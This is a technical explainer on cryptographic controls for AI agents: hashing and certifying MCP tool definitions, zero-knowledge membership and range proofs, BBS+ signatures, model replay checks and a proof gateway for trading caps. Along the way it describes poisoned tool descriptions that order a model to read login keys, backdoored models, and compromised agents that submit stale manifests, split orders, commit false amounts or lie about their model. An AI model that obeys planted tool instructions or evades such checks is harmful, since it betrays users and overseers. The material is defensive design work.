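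## Committing to a tool's specification and proving facts about it

A pinned hash is reliable only if the reviewer who approves a tool and the client that checks it later hash exactly the same bytes. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the fields. Include everything the model reads (name, title, description and both schemas), plus the version, the permissions and the annotations. The server's address belongs there too, because it can change while the name stays the same.
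2. Write the fields in canonical form, a format that allows only one way of writing the same data.
3. If the definition is secret, add a random salt of at least 16 bytes.
4. Hash the result with SHA-256.
5. Have a reviewer read the definition and sign the hash, with an expiry date.
6. Publish the signed hash where every client sees the same copy, such as a transparency log.
7. At each call, recompute the hash from the definition now in the model's context, and refuse the call if it differs.

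Step 2 is easy to get wrong because MCP messages use JSON, a text format in which the order of fields carries no meaning. A server could send `{"name":"get_weather","version":"2"}` one day and `{"version":"2","name":"get_weather"}` the next, and any program would read both as the same tool. But the bytes differ, so the SHA-256 hashes differ too and the client raises a false alarm. RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* prevents this by sorting the fields and fixing how to write each number and string. It does not reorder lists, so a manifest (the complete list of an agent's tools) needs its own rule, such as sorting the tools by name. It also preserves the text inside strings exactly, which a security check needs because invisible characters in a description still reach the model.

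The salt protects definitions that an outsider could guess. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, hashed a manifest of 100 tools in 51.6 microseconds on an Apple M2, or about half a microsecond per tool. At that speed, an outsider with 20,000 definitions from public servers could hash them all in about 10 milliseconds and compare the results with a company's published hash. If that hash were unsalted, a match would identify the company's secret tool. With a 16-byte salt, the outsider would have to try up to $2^{128}$ salts for each definition. The company gives the salt only to the clients that run the check.

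### Proving that a hidden tool is on an approved list

Suppose an auditor approves 1,024 tools. A supplier uses one of them on a customer's data and wants to show that the tool was approved without revealing which one it was, because its choice of tools is a trade secret.

The auditor hashes each of the 1,024 definitions to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs to get 512 values, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains after ten rounds. The auditor then signs and publishes the root. To show that a tool is on the list, the supplier could send its definition and the neighbouring hash at each of the ten levels, a total of 320 bytes of hashes at 32 bytes each. The customer hashes upwards from the definition and checks that the result equals the root.

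That check reveals the tool, so the supplier runs it inside a zero-knowledge proof. The witness is the definition, the ten neighbouring hashes and ten bits that encode whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right. The root is public. *Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in Zcash, where a user proves they know the secret behind some leaf of a tree without revealing the leaf.

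Anyone with a copy of the approved list, including a supplier who used a different tool, can prove that they know an entry on it. For tools, the statement therefore needs a second public value, a salted commitment to the tool, which the gateway writes into the signed receipt for the call. The circuit checks that this commitment and the path start from the same leaf. The customer still has to trust that the gateway committed to the tool it called.

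### How large the circuit is

Hashing inside the circuit takes the most computation. For a tree with 30 levels, Grassi and colleagues count 826,020 constraints (the equations that make up a circuit) with SHA-256 and 7,290 with Poseidon, a hash function they designed for proofs. That is 27,534 and 243 constraints per hash, respectively.

SHA-256 takes many equations to prove because it shuffles and combines individual bits, and a circuit over large numbers needs separate equations for them. Poseidon works directly on the large numbers. The version for binary trees keeps three numbers and repeatedly raises them to the fifth power, with additions and multiplications by constants in between that add almost no equations. Eight rounds raise all three numbers to the fifth power and 57 rounds raise only one, which makes $8 \times 3 + 57 = 81$ fifth powers. Each takes three multiplications ($x^2$,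 $x^4$, $x^5$), for a total of $81 \times 3 = 243$.

Suppose the hidden tool has a 2,000-byte description. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so the description and its 9 bytes of padding take 32 blocks. A Poseidon number holds 31 whole bytes, so the description takes 65 numbers and a salt takes one more. Poseidon processes two numbers per run, so it needs 33 runs.

| Part of the circuit | SHA-256 runs | SHA-256 constraints | Poseidon runs | Poseidon constraints |
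|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through 1,024 tools | 10 | 275,340 | 10 | 2,430 |
| 2,000-byte description | 32 | 881,088 | 33 | 8,019 |
| Total | 42 | 1,156,428 | 43 | 10,449 |

The commitment in the receipt adds one more short hash. The SHA-256 figure for the path assumes one block per level, but in standard SHA-256, padding a pair of hashes takes a second block, which would roughly double the figure.

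Zhou measured 174 milliseconds for a Groth16 proof with 19,238 constraints and 750 milliseconds for one with about 73,000, again on an Apple M2, or about 10 microseconds per constraint. At this rate, the Poseidon circuit would take about a tenth of a second to prove and the SHA-256 circuit about 12 seconds.

Bulletproofs would be a poor choice for this job. Grassi and colleagues needed 8.4 seconds to make a proof for a 30-level path in a binary Poseidon tree, using the fastest curve they tried, and they cite 582 seconds for SHA-256. They claim in their abstract a proof of this kind "in less than a second", but only some of their measured verification times are that short.

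A designer can shrink the circuit further. If the supplier only has to prove membership, the circuit can start from the leaf and skip the description, which removes more than three quarters of the work. A wider version of Poseidon takes in eight numbers per run at 405 constraints, so hashing the description takes nine runs and 3,645 constraints. *zkSAS* (2026), a system for proving facts about radio spectrum allocation, takes in 15 numbers per run, mixes them with the previous result, and fills up the last chunk with zeros. That padding is safe when the circuit fixes the length of the message. Tool descriptions vary in length, so the hash should also include the length. Otherwise, a message that ends in zeros could have the same hash as a shorter one.

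Proving facts about the description is also awkward. A proof that an English text doesn't mention payments would have to search it byte by byte, and would show little about what the tool can do. A separate permissions field with fixed codes is better, because a circuit can read it with a few constraints.

### Whether to rely on Poseidon

Existing MCP clients are likely to pin SHA-256 hashes, so a reviewer who wants proofs that take little compute would sign two hashes of the same definition, one made with SHA-256 and one with Poseidon. Using Poseidon carries some risk. Ivezic (2026) reports in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, announced in August 2026 that the foundation was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer in favour of SHA or BLAKE, another conventional hash family.

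No one had published a practical attack on the recommended versions by then. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) presents new attacks on versions with fewer rounds and states that the recommended ones remain intact. *Midpoint Reset* (Jo, 2026) gives two inputs with the same hash in a version with all its rounds, but Jo found them only by choosing one of Poseidon's internal matrices to suit the other constants. The lesson is to use the published parameters and refuse a matrix that a vendor has picked. The faster variant, Poseidon2, has had more problems. According to Ivezic, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said in February that fixing them would require more rounds or a return to the original Poseidon.

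Drake's main reason for the change was speed. A prototype called Flock proves 42,100 SHA-256 blocks a second on one core of an Apple M4 Max, so the 42 blocks in the example would take about a millisecond. But Flock reaches this rate only on large batches of identical computations, and its developers advise against production use. For now, Poseidon seems a reasonable choice for proofs that matter only for months. If an auditor must rely on a commitment for decades, I would want a SHA-256 hash alongside the Poseidon hash. In either case, the hash function should be easy to replace.

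### Proving that a tool is not on a list

A Merkle path can only prove that an entry is present, but if the publisher sorts the leaves, a prover can also show that a hidden value $x$ is absent from a list of banned tools. The prover shows two leaves $a$ and $b$ in adjacent positions with $a < x < b$. In a sorted list, $x$ could only have been between them. For 1,024 entries, the two paths take 20 hashes, which is 4,860 constraints with Poseidon or 550,680 with SHA-256, plus a few hundred for each comparison. The checker has to trust the publisher to have sorted the list, or sort it themselves if it is public.

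Absence proofs work badly for descriptions. If the banned entry is the hash of a poisoned description, an attacker can change one comma in the description and get a hash that is not on the list. The entries should be identifiers that the attacker can't change so easily, such as the serial numbers of revoked certificates or the keys of banned publishers.

A company that wants to prove that none of its tools can send email must make a claim about every entry in its manifest, and the circuit can read them all. Suppose there are 64 tools, and each leaf is the hash of two numbers, a salted hash of the definition and a 16-bit permission code. Rebuilding the tree takes 64 hashes for the leaves and 63 for the levels above, or 30,861 Poseidon constraints. Extracting the email bit from all 64 codes adds about 1,100 constraints. At Zhou's rate, the proof would take about a third of a second. Proving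 a claim about a whole manifest is therefore practical as long as the circuit doesn't have to hash the full descriptions again.

### Selective disclosure with BBS+ signatures

Merkle proofs for the same manifest all lead to the same root, so two customers who compare their proofs can tell that they dealt with the same agent. BBS+ signatures avoid this by letting an issuer sign a list of values, after which the holder can reveal only some of them and prove that the issuer signed them all.

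The issuer has a secret key $x$, and everyone knows the curve points $G, H_0, \dots, H_L$. To sign the values $m_1, \dots, m_L$, the issuer picks random numbers $e$ and $s$ and computes

$$A = \frac{1}{x+e}\left(G + sH_0 + m_1H_1 + \dots + m_LH_L\right).$$

The part in brackets resembles a Pedersen commitment with a separate point for each value. Dividing by $x + e$ requires the issuer's key, so the holder can't produce a valid $A$ for a different list. The signature is $(A, e, s)$.

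To show a few values, the holder disguises $A$ with fresh random numbers, sends the chosen values, and proves knowledge of the hidden ones with an extended form of Schnorr's protocol. Each proof looks new, so the customers can't link two of them unless the revealed values identify the agent. They can still count the hidden values, but a company can conceal how many tools it has by padding the list to a fixed length.

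In Zhou's version, the signed values include the agent's identity, its model, a hash for each tool and its limits. An agent can, for example, reveal its tool names and hide its model version. When an agent revealed 6 of 16 signed values, making a proof took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8. Zhou also proposes proofs that a hidden value obeys a rule, such as a trust level of at least 2. These also need a range proof, which the timings do not include.

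### Capability-bound certificates

Zhou, of the company Genupixel, uses these signatures as an optional part of a larger system. The system is based on a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's manifest and uses X.509, the same format as website certificates. The manifest lists each tool's identifier, version, permissions and hash. The certificate also specifies the model, the limits on what the agent may do, and how closely a rerun of the model should reproduce its outputs.

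When the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the agent's current manifest and compares the result with the certificate. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write code and run tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The hashes no longer match, so the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation approves the new manifest. Hashing the agent's own program wouldn't reveal the change, because the program stays the same when the agent adds a tool. The manifest hash excludes conversations and user preferences, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

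An agent can issue certificates to sub-agents, but their limits can be no wider than its own, and they must allow less further delegation. A verifier checks the signatures from the sub-agent back to a trusted root, which takes about 33 microseconds per signature. Verifying such a chain takes 97 microseconds, while the BBS+ version, which adds privacy, takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long. Either delay would be hard to notice in a tool call that takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

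Zhou proves that a changed manifest leads to a refusal if SHA-256 and the signatures are secure. The proof assumes that the verifier hashes the tools the agent actually has. The published algorithm takes the tool list as an input, so a compromised agent could submit the old list. A gateway that handles every tool call can prevent this by blocking tools that are not in the certificate. The BBS+ version depends even more on such a gateway because the verifier may not see the list at all.

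A certificate names a model but does not show that the agent used it. Zhou's main check is to replay the recorded input through the named model and compare the new output with the recorded one. The score, CharMatch, is the share of positions where the two texts have the same character. This measure is harsh because one extra letter near the start shifts everything after it.

Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model most repeatable:

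| Model | Average CharMatch between repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models had an average score of 0.114, so even Kimi K2.5's outputs resembled each other slightly more than they resembled those of other models. But the two sets of scores overlapped a lot. At the best threshold, 0.146, Zhou reports a Youden's J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) of 0.572, so the rate of rejecting genuine outputs and the rate of accepting substitutes add up to about 43%. If substitutes pass only 2% of the time, as Zhou assumes elsewhere, about 41% of genuine outputs fail.

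Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10 for prose, but the average for different models is 0.114, so a typical substitute would pass. Zhou mistakenly describes this average as well below the threshold. The size of the study is also unclear, since nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400. The broad finding that models differ greatly in repeatability probably still holds, but the thresholds should not be used as they stand.

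Zhou also calculates how much a series of successful replays can establish. If a substitute would fail on a fraction $p$ of prompts, it passes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 1% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible at 99% confidence, $p = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$. For 50 prompts that is 8.9%, and for 200 it is 2.3%. The bound is correct if the test prompts resemble real use, but a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase could affect far fewer than 2.3% of prompts. The bound also requires every check to pass, and a genuine model with a pass rate of 59% would almost never pass 50 in a row.

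In a separate test, Zhou fine-tuned three small open models to contain backdoors, and replay had a detection rate of at least 90% in every configuration. The altered models were easy to detect because their average CharMatch with the originals was 0.057, lower than the score for unrelated models. Zhou leaves open whether replay would catch a backdoor that an attacker had trained to preserve normal outputs.

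To keep the texts private, an agent can prove in zero knowledge that its output and the replayed output match closely enough. Generating this proof took 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters, and checking it took 1.3 milliseconds. The proof covers only the comparison, so an agent working alone could submit the same text twice. Someone trustworthy therefore has to run the replay.

The most realistic test of Zhou's system used a team of five agents with real calls to Claude. The system detected all seven attacks, which included an added tool, a replaced tool, an edited log and a sub-agent without a valid certificate. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to a task of about 60 seconds. OAuth, a common login standard, and OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard, detected none of the attacks, but neither is designed to. In one attack, an agent certified for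 Claude Sonnet 4 openly used Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent that lied about its model would have passed that check, and catching it would have depended on replay.

The other evidence is weaker. A small proxy program caught five attacks in under 165 microseconds each. Nine more scenarios are unit tests, which show that the code rejects a prepared bad input. Zhou used recorded attacks for two kinds of prompt injection. The system would not have stopped these attacks, but its log could help an investigator find the source afterwards. The test with 20 agents used simulated tool delays.

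Zhou also proves that one agent whose work nobody can verify undermines the checks on every agent after it. Even if the later agents process their inputs faithfully, no one knows whether those inputs are genuine. Zhou also claims that no agent can maximize capability, speed and security at the same time, but supports this only with an informal argument.

### When the hash matches and the tool is still bad

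All of these methods show that somebody approved a definition, and that it hasn't changed since, but not that they were right to approve it. The poisoned tool that Wang and colleagues describe, whose description contains an order to read the user's login keys, would pass every check in this section if a careless reviewer had signed it. Hiding the description makes this worse, because the customer can no longer spot the order. If descriptions stay secret, the customer needs a reviewer they trust to look for hidden instructions.

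A harmless description can also be false. For example, a tool described as a currency converter may send a copy of every request to its author. When the tool runs on someone else's server, the client never sees the code, and the server's owner can replace it without changing the definition. Chen and colleagues' tests of real servers suggest that such changes are fairly common, though mostly not malicious.

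Zhou narrows this gap for open-source tools by hashing the source code. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public name, version and interface, not the English description, so a server could apparently poison the description without changing the hash. Anyone who adopts the scheme should include the description in the hash.

Hashing the code helps most when the client runs that code itself. For remote tools, the client needs attestation or a proof that the stated code ran. The client can also enforce some claims directly. For example, if a tool is described in its metadata as needing no network access, the client can run it in a container without a network connection, so the code cannot reach the network.

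### Committing to the model behind a tool

Some tools are models, such as one that gives loan applicants a credit score. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that lets a bank prove to an auditor that a score came from the approved model without revealing the model.

The bank first hashes a bundle containing the model's weights, the compiled circuit and the settings it depends on. This hash is a public input to every proof. The auditor fixes a Merkle root over a set of approved test inputs, so the bank can't choose inputs that make the model look good. For each audited score, the bank proves that the committed model produced it from an approved input. To check the proof, the auditor needs only the proof itself, the bundle's hash, the Merkle root and a verification key.

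On an Apple M4 Pro, proving one result from a 110-parameter model took 0.61 seconds with ezkl, a toolkit for proofs about models, and 0.41 seconds with Groth16. A network with 7,800 parameters took 0.74 seconds. The 110-parameter model runs in 4.7 microseconds without a proof, so proving a result takes around 100,000 times as long as computing it. That is tolerable for an occasional audit but far too slow to do for every customer.

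The results for larger models are harder to interpret. Five image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds. The paper attributes this to ezkl padding every circuit to the same size. But the largest model does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and each figure comes from a single run, so it would be unwise to plan around these timings.

The paper also tested proving only a random sample of results. At a rate of one in 1,000, the average time for the smallest model fell to 1.5 milliseconds. However, the test stream had only 300 inputs. For the larger of the two small models, the average was below the time it took to run without any proofs, so the sample presumably contained no inputs.

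The proofs cover a version of the model with rounded numbers, which can introduce a relative error of up to one part in 1,000. A score close to the cut-off for a loan could end up on the wrong side. The more serious weakness, which the paper calls the deployment integrity gap, is that a dishonest bank could keep proving facts about the approved model while using another one for real customers. To close the gap, the paper recommends, but does not test, hardware attestation of the running service, signed logs of which model the service loads, or a chain of hashes over every answer it gives.

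### Updates and revocation

Every edit to an approved tool changes its leaf and the ten hashes above it, including the root. If the 1,024 tools changed at the monthly rate of 11.9% that Bharti found for servers, about 122 would change each month, or four a day. Each change also alters some of the neighbouring hashes that other tools need for their proofs, so suppliers have to fetch new paths, but they can keep the same circuit because the root is an input. A bank that changes its model under ZKMLOps has more to do, because a new bundle needs new proofs and, with Groth16, sometimes a new setup.

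If the auditor publishes one new root a day, a tool removed in the morning stays provable until the evening. A proof against last month's root also remains mathematically valid even if the auditor has since removed the tool, so the verifier has to insist on a recent root. The receipt for each call should record which root was current, so that an investigator can later tell whether the tool was approved at the time.

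Issuers usually revoke certificates by publishing a list of withdrawn serial numbers. With BBS+, the agent may hide the serial number, so the verifier can't look it up. The agent can instead prove in zero knowledge that its number is absent from a sorted revocation list, or the issuer can make certificates expire within hours and require agents to reveal the expiry date. Short lifetimes are simpler, but a stolen or outdated certificate works until it expires.

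Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, at under 100 microseconds each. The computation is trivial, but someone has to read 520 changes. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and wildcards, such as accepting any 2.x version of a search tool. Both reduce the work by accepting new code without a fresh review, which the certificate was meant to prevent. Wildcards are therefore best kept for harmless tools, whose signed updates a client might accept anyway.

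## Proving that a value in a tool call obeys a rule

Many rules for agents limit a number, such as the size of an order, the price of a purchase or the age of a customer. If the checker isn't allowed to see the number, the prover can commit to it and attach a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two bounds. Range proofs predate AI agents, and digital currencies use them to let a sender show that no hidden amount is negative.

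### Turning a cap into two ranges

The basic range proof covers only the numbers from 0 to $2^n - 1$, which are the ones that fit in $n$ binary digits. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, build any other range out of two of these. To show that a hidden value $v$ is at most a public cap:

1. The prover sends a Pedersen commitment to the value, $C_v = vG + rH$.
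2. The prover shows that $v$ lies in $[0, 2^n)$.
3. The verifier computes $C_d = \text{cap} \cdot G - C_v$, which equals $(\text{cap} - v)G - rH$. This is a commitment to the difference $d = \text{cap} - v$.
4. The prover shows that $d$ also lies in $[0, 2^n)$. Since $d$ is then not negative, $v$ can't exceed the cap.

The verifier has to do step 3 itself. If it accepted the prover's own commitment to $d$, a prover with an oversized order could commit to any small number and pass.

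Gopalakrishna's trading example represents amounts in cents using 32 binary digits, enough for up to about $42.9 million. The cap of $10 million is 1,000,000,000 cents and the hidden order of $7.35 million is 735,000,000, so the difference is 265,000,000. The order and the difference both fit in 32 binary digits, so the proof succeeds.

An order of $12.5 million also fits in 32 binary digits, but its difference is −250,000,000. Commitments work modulo the size of the group, $q$, which is about $2^{252}$, so the difference becomes $q - 250{,}000{,}000$, which takes more than 250 binary digits. The prover can't show that this number fits in 32 without breaking the cryptography.

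Step 2 is needed because without it a prover could commit to a negative order, as low as about −$32.9 million, and still pass step 4. This matters when a rule covers a total. Suppose an agent splits a $12.5 million order into two of $6.25 million, each of which passes the cap. The verifier could catch this by adding up the day's commitments and asking for the same kind of proof about the sum. But a single negative order could lower the sum enough for the split order to pass.

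### How the proof gets short

The prover still has to show that a hidden number fits in $n$ binary digits. In the simpler of the two methods in Gopalakrishna's prototype, the prover commits to each digit separately, as $C_i = b_iG + r_iH$. Adding up these commitments with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on gives $C_v$, which links the digits to the hidden number.

The prover then shows that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The prover knows which multiple of $H$ equals $C_i$ if the digit is 0, or $C_i - G$ if it is 1. The prover makes a genuine Schnorr proof for the true case and fakes one for the other by running the steps backwards from a challenge chosen in advance. The verifier requires the two challenges to add up to the output of a hash, so the prover can choose only one of them freely. The verifier can't tell which proof is genuine.

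Dozens of small proofs take up a lot of space. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, replace them with a single equation. Write the digits as a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and let $b_i = a_i - 1$. Every digit is valid if $a_i b_i = 0$ for all $i$. Instead of checking $n$ equations, the verifier picks a random $y$ and checks one:

$$a_1b_1 + y\,a_2b_2 + y^2a_3b_3 + \dots + y^{n-1}a_nb_n = 0.$$

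If any digit is invalid, the sum is zero with probability at most $n/q$, or about 32 in $2^{252}$. A second random number is used to combine this check with the conditions that the digits add up to $v$ and that each $b_i$ is $a_i - 1$. The combined condition is that multiplying two lists of 32 numbers entry by entry and adding the results gives a certain total.

To avoid sending all 64 numbers in the lists, the prover folds each list in half, sends two curve points that let the verifier follow the fold, and repeats until each list has one entry. For 32 entries this takes five rounds and ten points. The rest of the proof is four points and five numbers. The whole proof is therefore 19 items of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes, the size Gopalakrishna measured.

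### The Proof Gateway

The Proof Gateway, Gopalakrishna's prototype, puts range proofs into the path of a tool call. An order goes through it as follows:

1. A governance team publishes the rule `pretrade_notional_cap@v1`, which records the cap, the number of digits and the unit, and signs it.
2. Before the trading agent places an order, the gateway issues a request context. This contains a one-time number (a nonce), the rule and its version, the names of both agents, the order's identifier and the time.
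3. Prover software next to the order system reads the amount, commits to it and makes the proof, with the request context as part of the hash.
4. The trading agent attaches the commitment and the proof to its call and leaves out the amount.
5. The gateway checks the signature on the rule again, verifies the proof and adds an entry to its log.
6. The risk agent receives the answer ALLOW and a reference to the log entry.

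The signature in step 1 prevents an agent from writing its own rules. Without it, an agent could register a cap of $2^{31}$ cents, about $21.5 million, and produce a valid proof that it complied. The gateway contains no language model, so an attacker can't use a cleverly worded message to make it accept a bad proof.

For step 4, Gopalakrishna defines an attachment called `zk-attach/v0`. It is sent as an extra parameter of an MCP `tools/call` request, or as part of a message in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another. One gateway serves both protocols and keeps a single log.

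Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, the commitment, a hash of the proof, the rule's version, the agents and the result, but not the amount. An auditor who has the proof can verify it again years later in a millisecond or two. The hash chain exposes an edit to an old entry, but an operator could rebuild the whole chain undetected unless someone outside the firm keeps a copy of a recent hash.

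Gopalakrishna hides the order even from the firm's own risk agent because a private client's order is personal data, and EU data protection law limits its use to what the purpose requires. A risk agent that only has to check whether the order is under a cap doesn't need the amount. The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to check a statement about a person without seeing the data. Neither law requires a firm to use such proofs between agents.

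### Speed and size

Gopalakrishna measured two engines on one virtual core of a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon. The figures are medians from a single logged run, except the proving time for 16 separate proofs, which is the time for one proof multiplied by 16.

| Proof | Size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit range, digit by digit | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| One 32-bit range, Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
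| One 64-bit range, Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Sixteen 64-bit ranges, separate Bulletproofs | 10,752 bytes | about 184 ms | 28.5 ms |
| Sixteen 64-bit ranges, one combined Bulletproof | 928 bytes | 173 ms | 13.7 ms |

Combining sixteen proofs into one makes them 11.6 times smaller and halves the checking time, but saves almost no proving time. It therefore suits a batch of records sent between departments better than a single urgent call. The log also becomes less detailed, with one entry for the whole batch.

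The figures of 608 bytes and 6.2 ms are for one range, and a cap needs two. By the size formula, a combined proof of two 32-bit ranges is 672 bytes. It covers the same 64 digits as one 64-bit range, so it should take about 11.5 ms to make and 1.8 ms to check. This total of about 13 ms is more realistic than the roughly 7 ms Gopalakrishna quotes for the whole cap check. Basu's receipts add about the same delay to a response, and it is fast enough for most tool calls. Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 ms for a check inside a real-time loop.

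These timings are believable because others have measured the same software. docs.rs' *bulletproofs 5.0.0*, the documentation for the faster engine's library, lists 11.3 ms to prove and 1.49 ms to check a 64-bit range on a 3.5 GHz Intel desktop chip. Using the chip's vector instructions reduces the times to 7.3 ms and 1.04 ms. The proofs are also in live use outside AI. The Aptos blockchain has a built-in verifier for them, and Aptos' *ristretto255_bulletproofs* page says it accepts ranges of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits and batches of up to 16.

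### Attacks on the gateway

Gopalakrishna reports eleven adversarial tests, all with the intended result:

- An honest proof passed, and the prover software refused to make one for the $12.5 million order.
- The verifier rejected a proof with one flipped bit and another with two digit commitments swapped.
- It rejected a valid proof when the one-time number or the version of the rule had changed.
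- The registry turned away an unsigned rule and a rule signed with the wrong key.
- An edit to an old log entry broke the hash chain.
- The verifier rejected a "digit" with the value 2, and none of 2,000 random forgeries succeeded.

The tampering and replay tests are useful because they exercise the code that developers most often get wrong. The 2,000 forgeries are much weaker evidence, because a random guess has almost no chance against even a badly flawed proof system, and a real attacker would look for the flaw. Gopalakrishna calls this test a sanity check and bases the security claim on the published proofs behind the two methods.

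Further checks used live calls between a client agent and a trading venue's server. Over MCP, the server accepted a compliant order. It refused calls with no proof, a tampered proof, or a proof borrowed from another order, and it refused an order above the cap. An order sent over A2A reached the same ledger. In all, 19 protocol checks passed. Gopalakrishna also ran the system on a local Kubernetes cluster, where connections failed with the network rules on and succeeded with them off, confirming that the rules isolated the prover.

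### Tying a proof to one request

A valid proof is a string of bytes that an attacker can copy. If a proof for a small order also worked for a large one, an agent could reuse it indefinitely.

The request context prevents this by changing the challenge. In the small Schnorr example ($g = 2$, $p = 23$, $y = 13$), the proof with $a = 8$ and $z = 5$ passed the check $g^z = a \cdot y^e$ for the challenge $e = 5$. Suppose an attacker attaches the same proof to another order, whose identifier changes the hash, and therefore the challenge, to 2. The left side is still $2^5$, or 9 modulo 23, but the right side is now $8 \times 13^2$, or 18, so the verifier rejects the proof. In software, the prover and verifier must start from identical transcripts, which record all the inputs to the hash. A verifier that builds its own transcript from the order it is about to approve gets this protection automatically.

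The hash does not stop someone from sending the same proof for the same order twice, because the context is the same both times. The gateway has to record the one-time numbers it has accepted and reject any proof that reuses one. It also issues the numbers itself, so a prover can't stockpile proofs unless the operator allows it.

Changing the policy invalidates a proof, just as changing the order does. If the governance team lowers the cap and publishes version 2, every proof made under version 1 fails at once. That is the safe outcome, but orders already on their way fail too, so the team has to decide whether the agents that sent them should try again or ask a person.

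The signature on an agent's payment can leave out some terms of the deal. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines payments in stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. The shopping protocol may specify the merchant, the order, the amount and the company that submits the payment, but the token's code enforces only the fields that the wallet signed. Of 26,653 authorisations sampled on the Base network, 98.7% followed a path that lets anyone holding the signature redeem them. The signature fixes the recipient and the amount, so the holder couldn't simply keep the money, but it doesn't by itself tie the payment to a particular order.

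Their fix is close to Gopalakrishna's. The wallet already signs a one-time number, so the software fills that number's field with a commitment to the full terms. In tests on copies of the deployed token code, their implementation rejected all 10,800 altered orders.

### Why calls without a proof must fail

A compromised agent that can't forge a proof will try to send the call without one. If the server treats proofs as optional, perhaps to support older clients, that call will go through unchecked. The server therefore has to refuse any call that falls under a rule and has no valid proof.

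The proofs in the gateway's log cover only orders that go through the gateway. Suppose the trading venue also accepts orders through an older web interface. An agent with a password for that interface can place a $12.5 million order there, and every proof in the log will still be valid. An operator should list every way to trigger the action and close or guard each one before spending time on cryptography.

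### Whether the committed value is the real one

The prover chooses the number inside the commitment. A dishonest trading agent with a $12.5 million order could commit to $7.35 million and prove, correctly, that this is below the cap. A unit error can have the same effect. If a program reads the order in dollars but the cap is 1,000,000,000 cents, it would commit to 12,500,000, which is below the cap.

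Gopalakrishna describes two ways to ensure source integrity, meaning that the committed value is the one on record. In the better one, the prover runs next to the order system, which signs the commitment. The trading agent never handles the amount, so it can't substitute another. In the other, the order system gives the agent the amount and a signature covering it. The agent then sees the amount, but the other agents don't, and the order system needs fewer changes.

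For a spending limit, the system that executes the order can also check the amount, which it has to learn anyway. If the prover sends that system the random number $r$ over an encrypted channel, the system can recompute $vG + rH$ for the amount it is about to execute and stop if the result differs from the approved commitment. This solves most of the problem, because the rule limits what the firm executes, not what it records. The check doesn't help with a salary or a diagnosis, where nobody acts on the value directly.

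When a value changes slowly, an issuer can sign it in advance. In *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, an issuer certifies facts about an agent, such as its score from a security audit. The agent can later prove that the score meets a rule such as "at least 80" without revealing the score. This works for an audit score that stays valid for months, but not for an order's amount, which doesn't exist until the agent places the order. If the value comes from an outside website that doesn't sign its data, the zkTLS methods are another option.

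### Binding hardware attestation to the proof

Gopalakrishna's more ambitious answer is to run the prover in a processor's protected area, or enclave, and have the hardware attest which program read the value. Simply sending an attestation alongside a proof is not enough. An attacker could take a genuine attestation from yesterday's honest run and send it with today's dishonest proof. The design ties the two together in both directions:

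1. The enclave reads the amount and computes the commitment $C_v$.
2. It requests an attestation and puts into it a hash of $C_v$, the rule and its version, the gateway's one-time number and the order's identifier. The attestation is then useless with any other commitment or order.
3. It adds a hash of the finished attestation to the proof's transcript and makes the proof, which then fails with any other attestation.

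The attestation and the proof share a one-time number and an expiry. If each had its own, an attacker could pair a fresh attestation with an old proof that was still valid.

The gateway also needs the hash of the approved prover, which the governance team signs just as it signs the cap. This prevents a compromised agent from using its own prover. To approve a request, the gateway checks the attestation's signature chain, the prover's hash, the freshness of the one-time number and the hash from step 2. It then verifies the proof and logs a hash of the attestation.

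Gopalakrishna implemented all of this, with 21 unit tests, but used a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive. The tests therefore show that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects mismatched ones, but not whether it resists an attacker who controls the machine. An attestation from real hardware would add several kilobytes to each request, many times the size of the proof. Every rebuild of the prover also changes its hash, so the governance team would have to sign again after each update.

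A bug in an early version showed that the two-way link breaks if the prover and the gateway handle attestations differently. The prover always attested, but the gateway expected an attestation only if the team had registered an approved program. When no program was registered, the two sides computed different transcripts and every proof failed. The unit tests missed the bug, but a full end-to-end run caught it.

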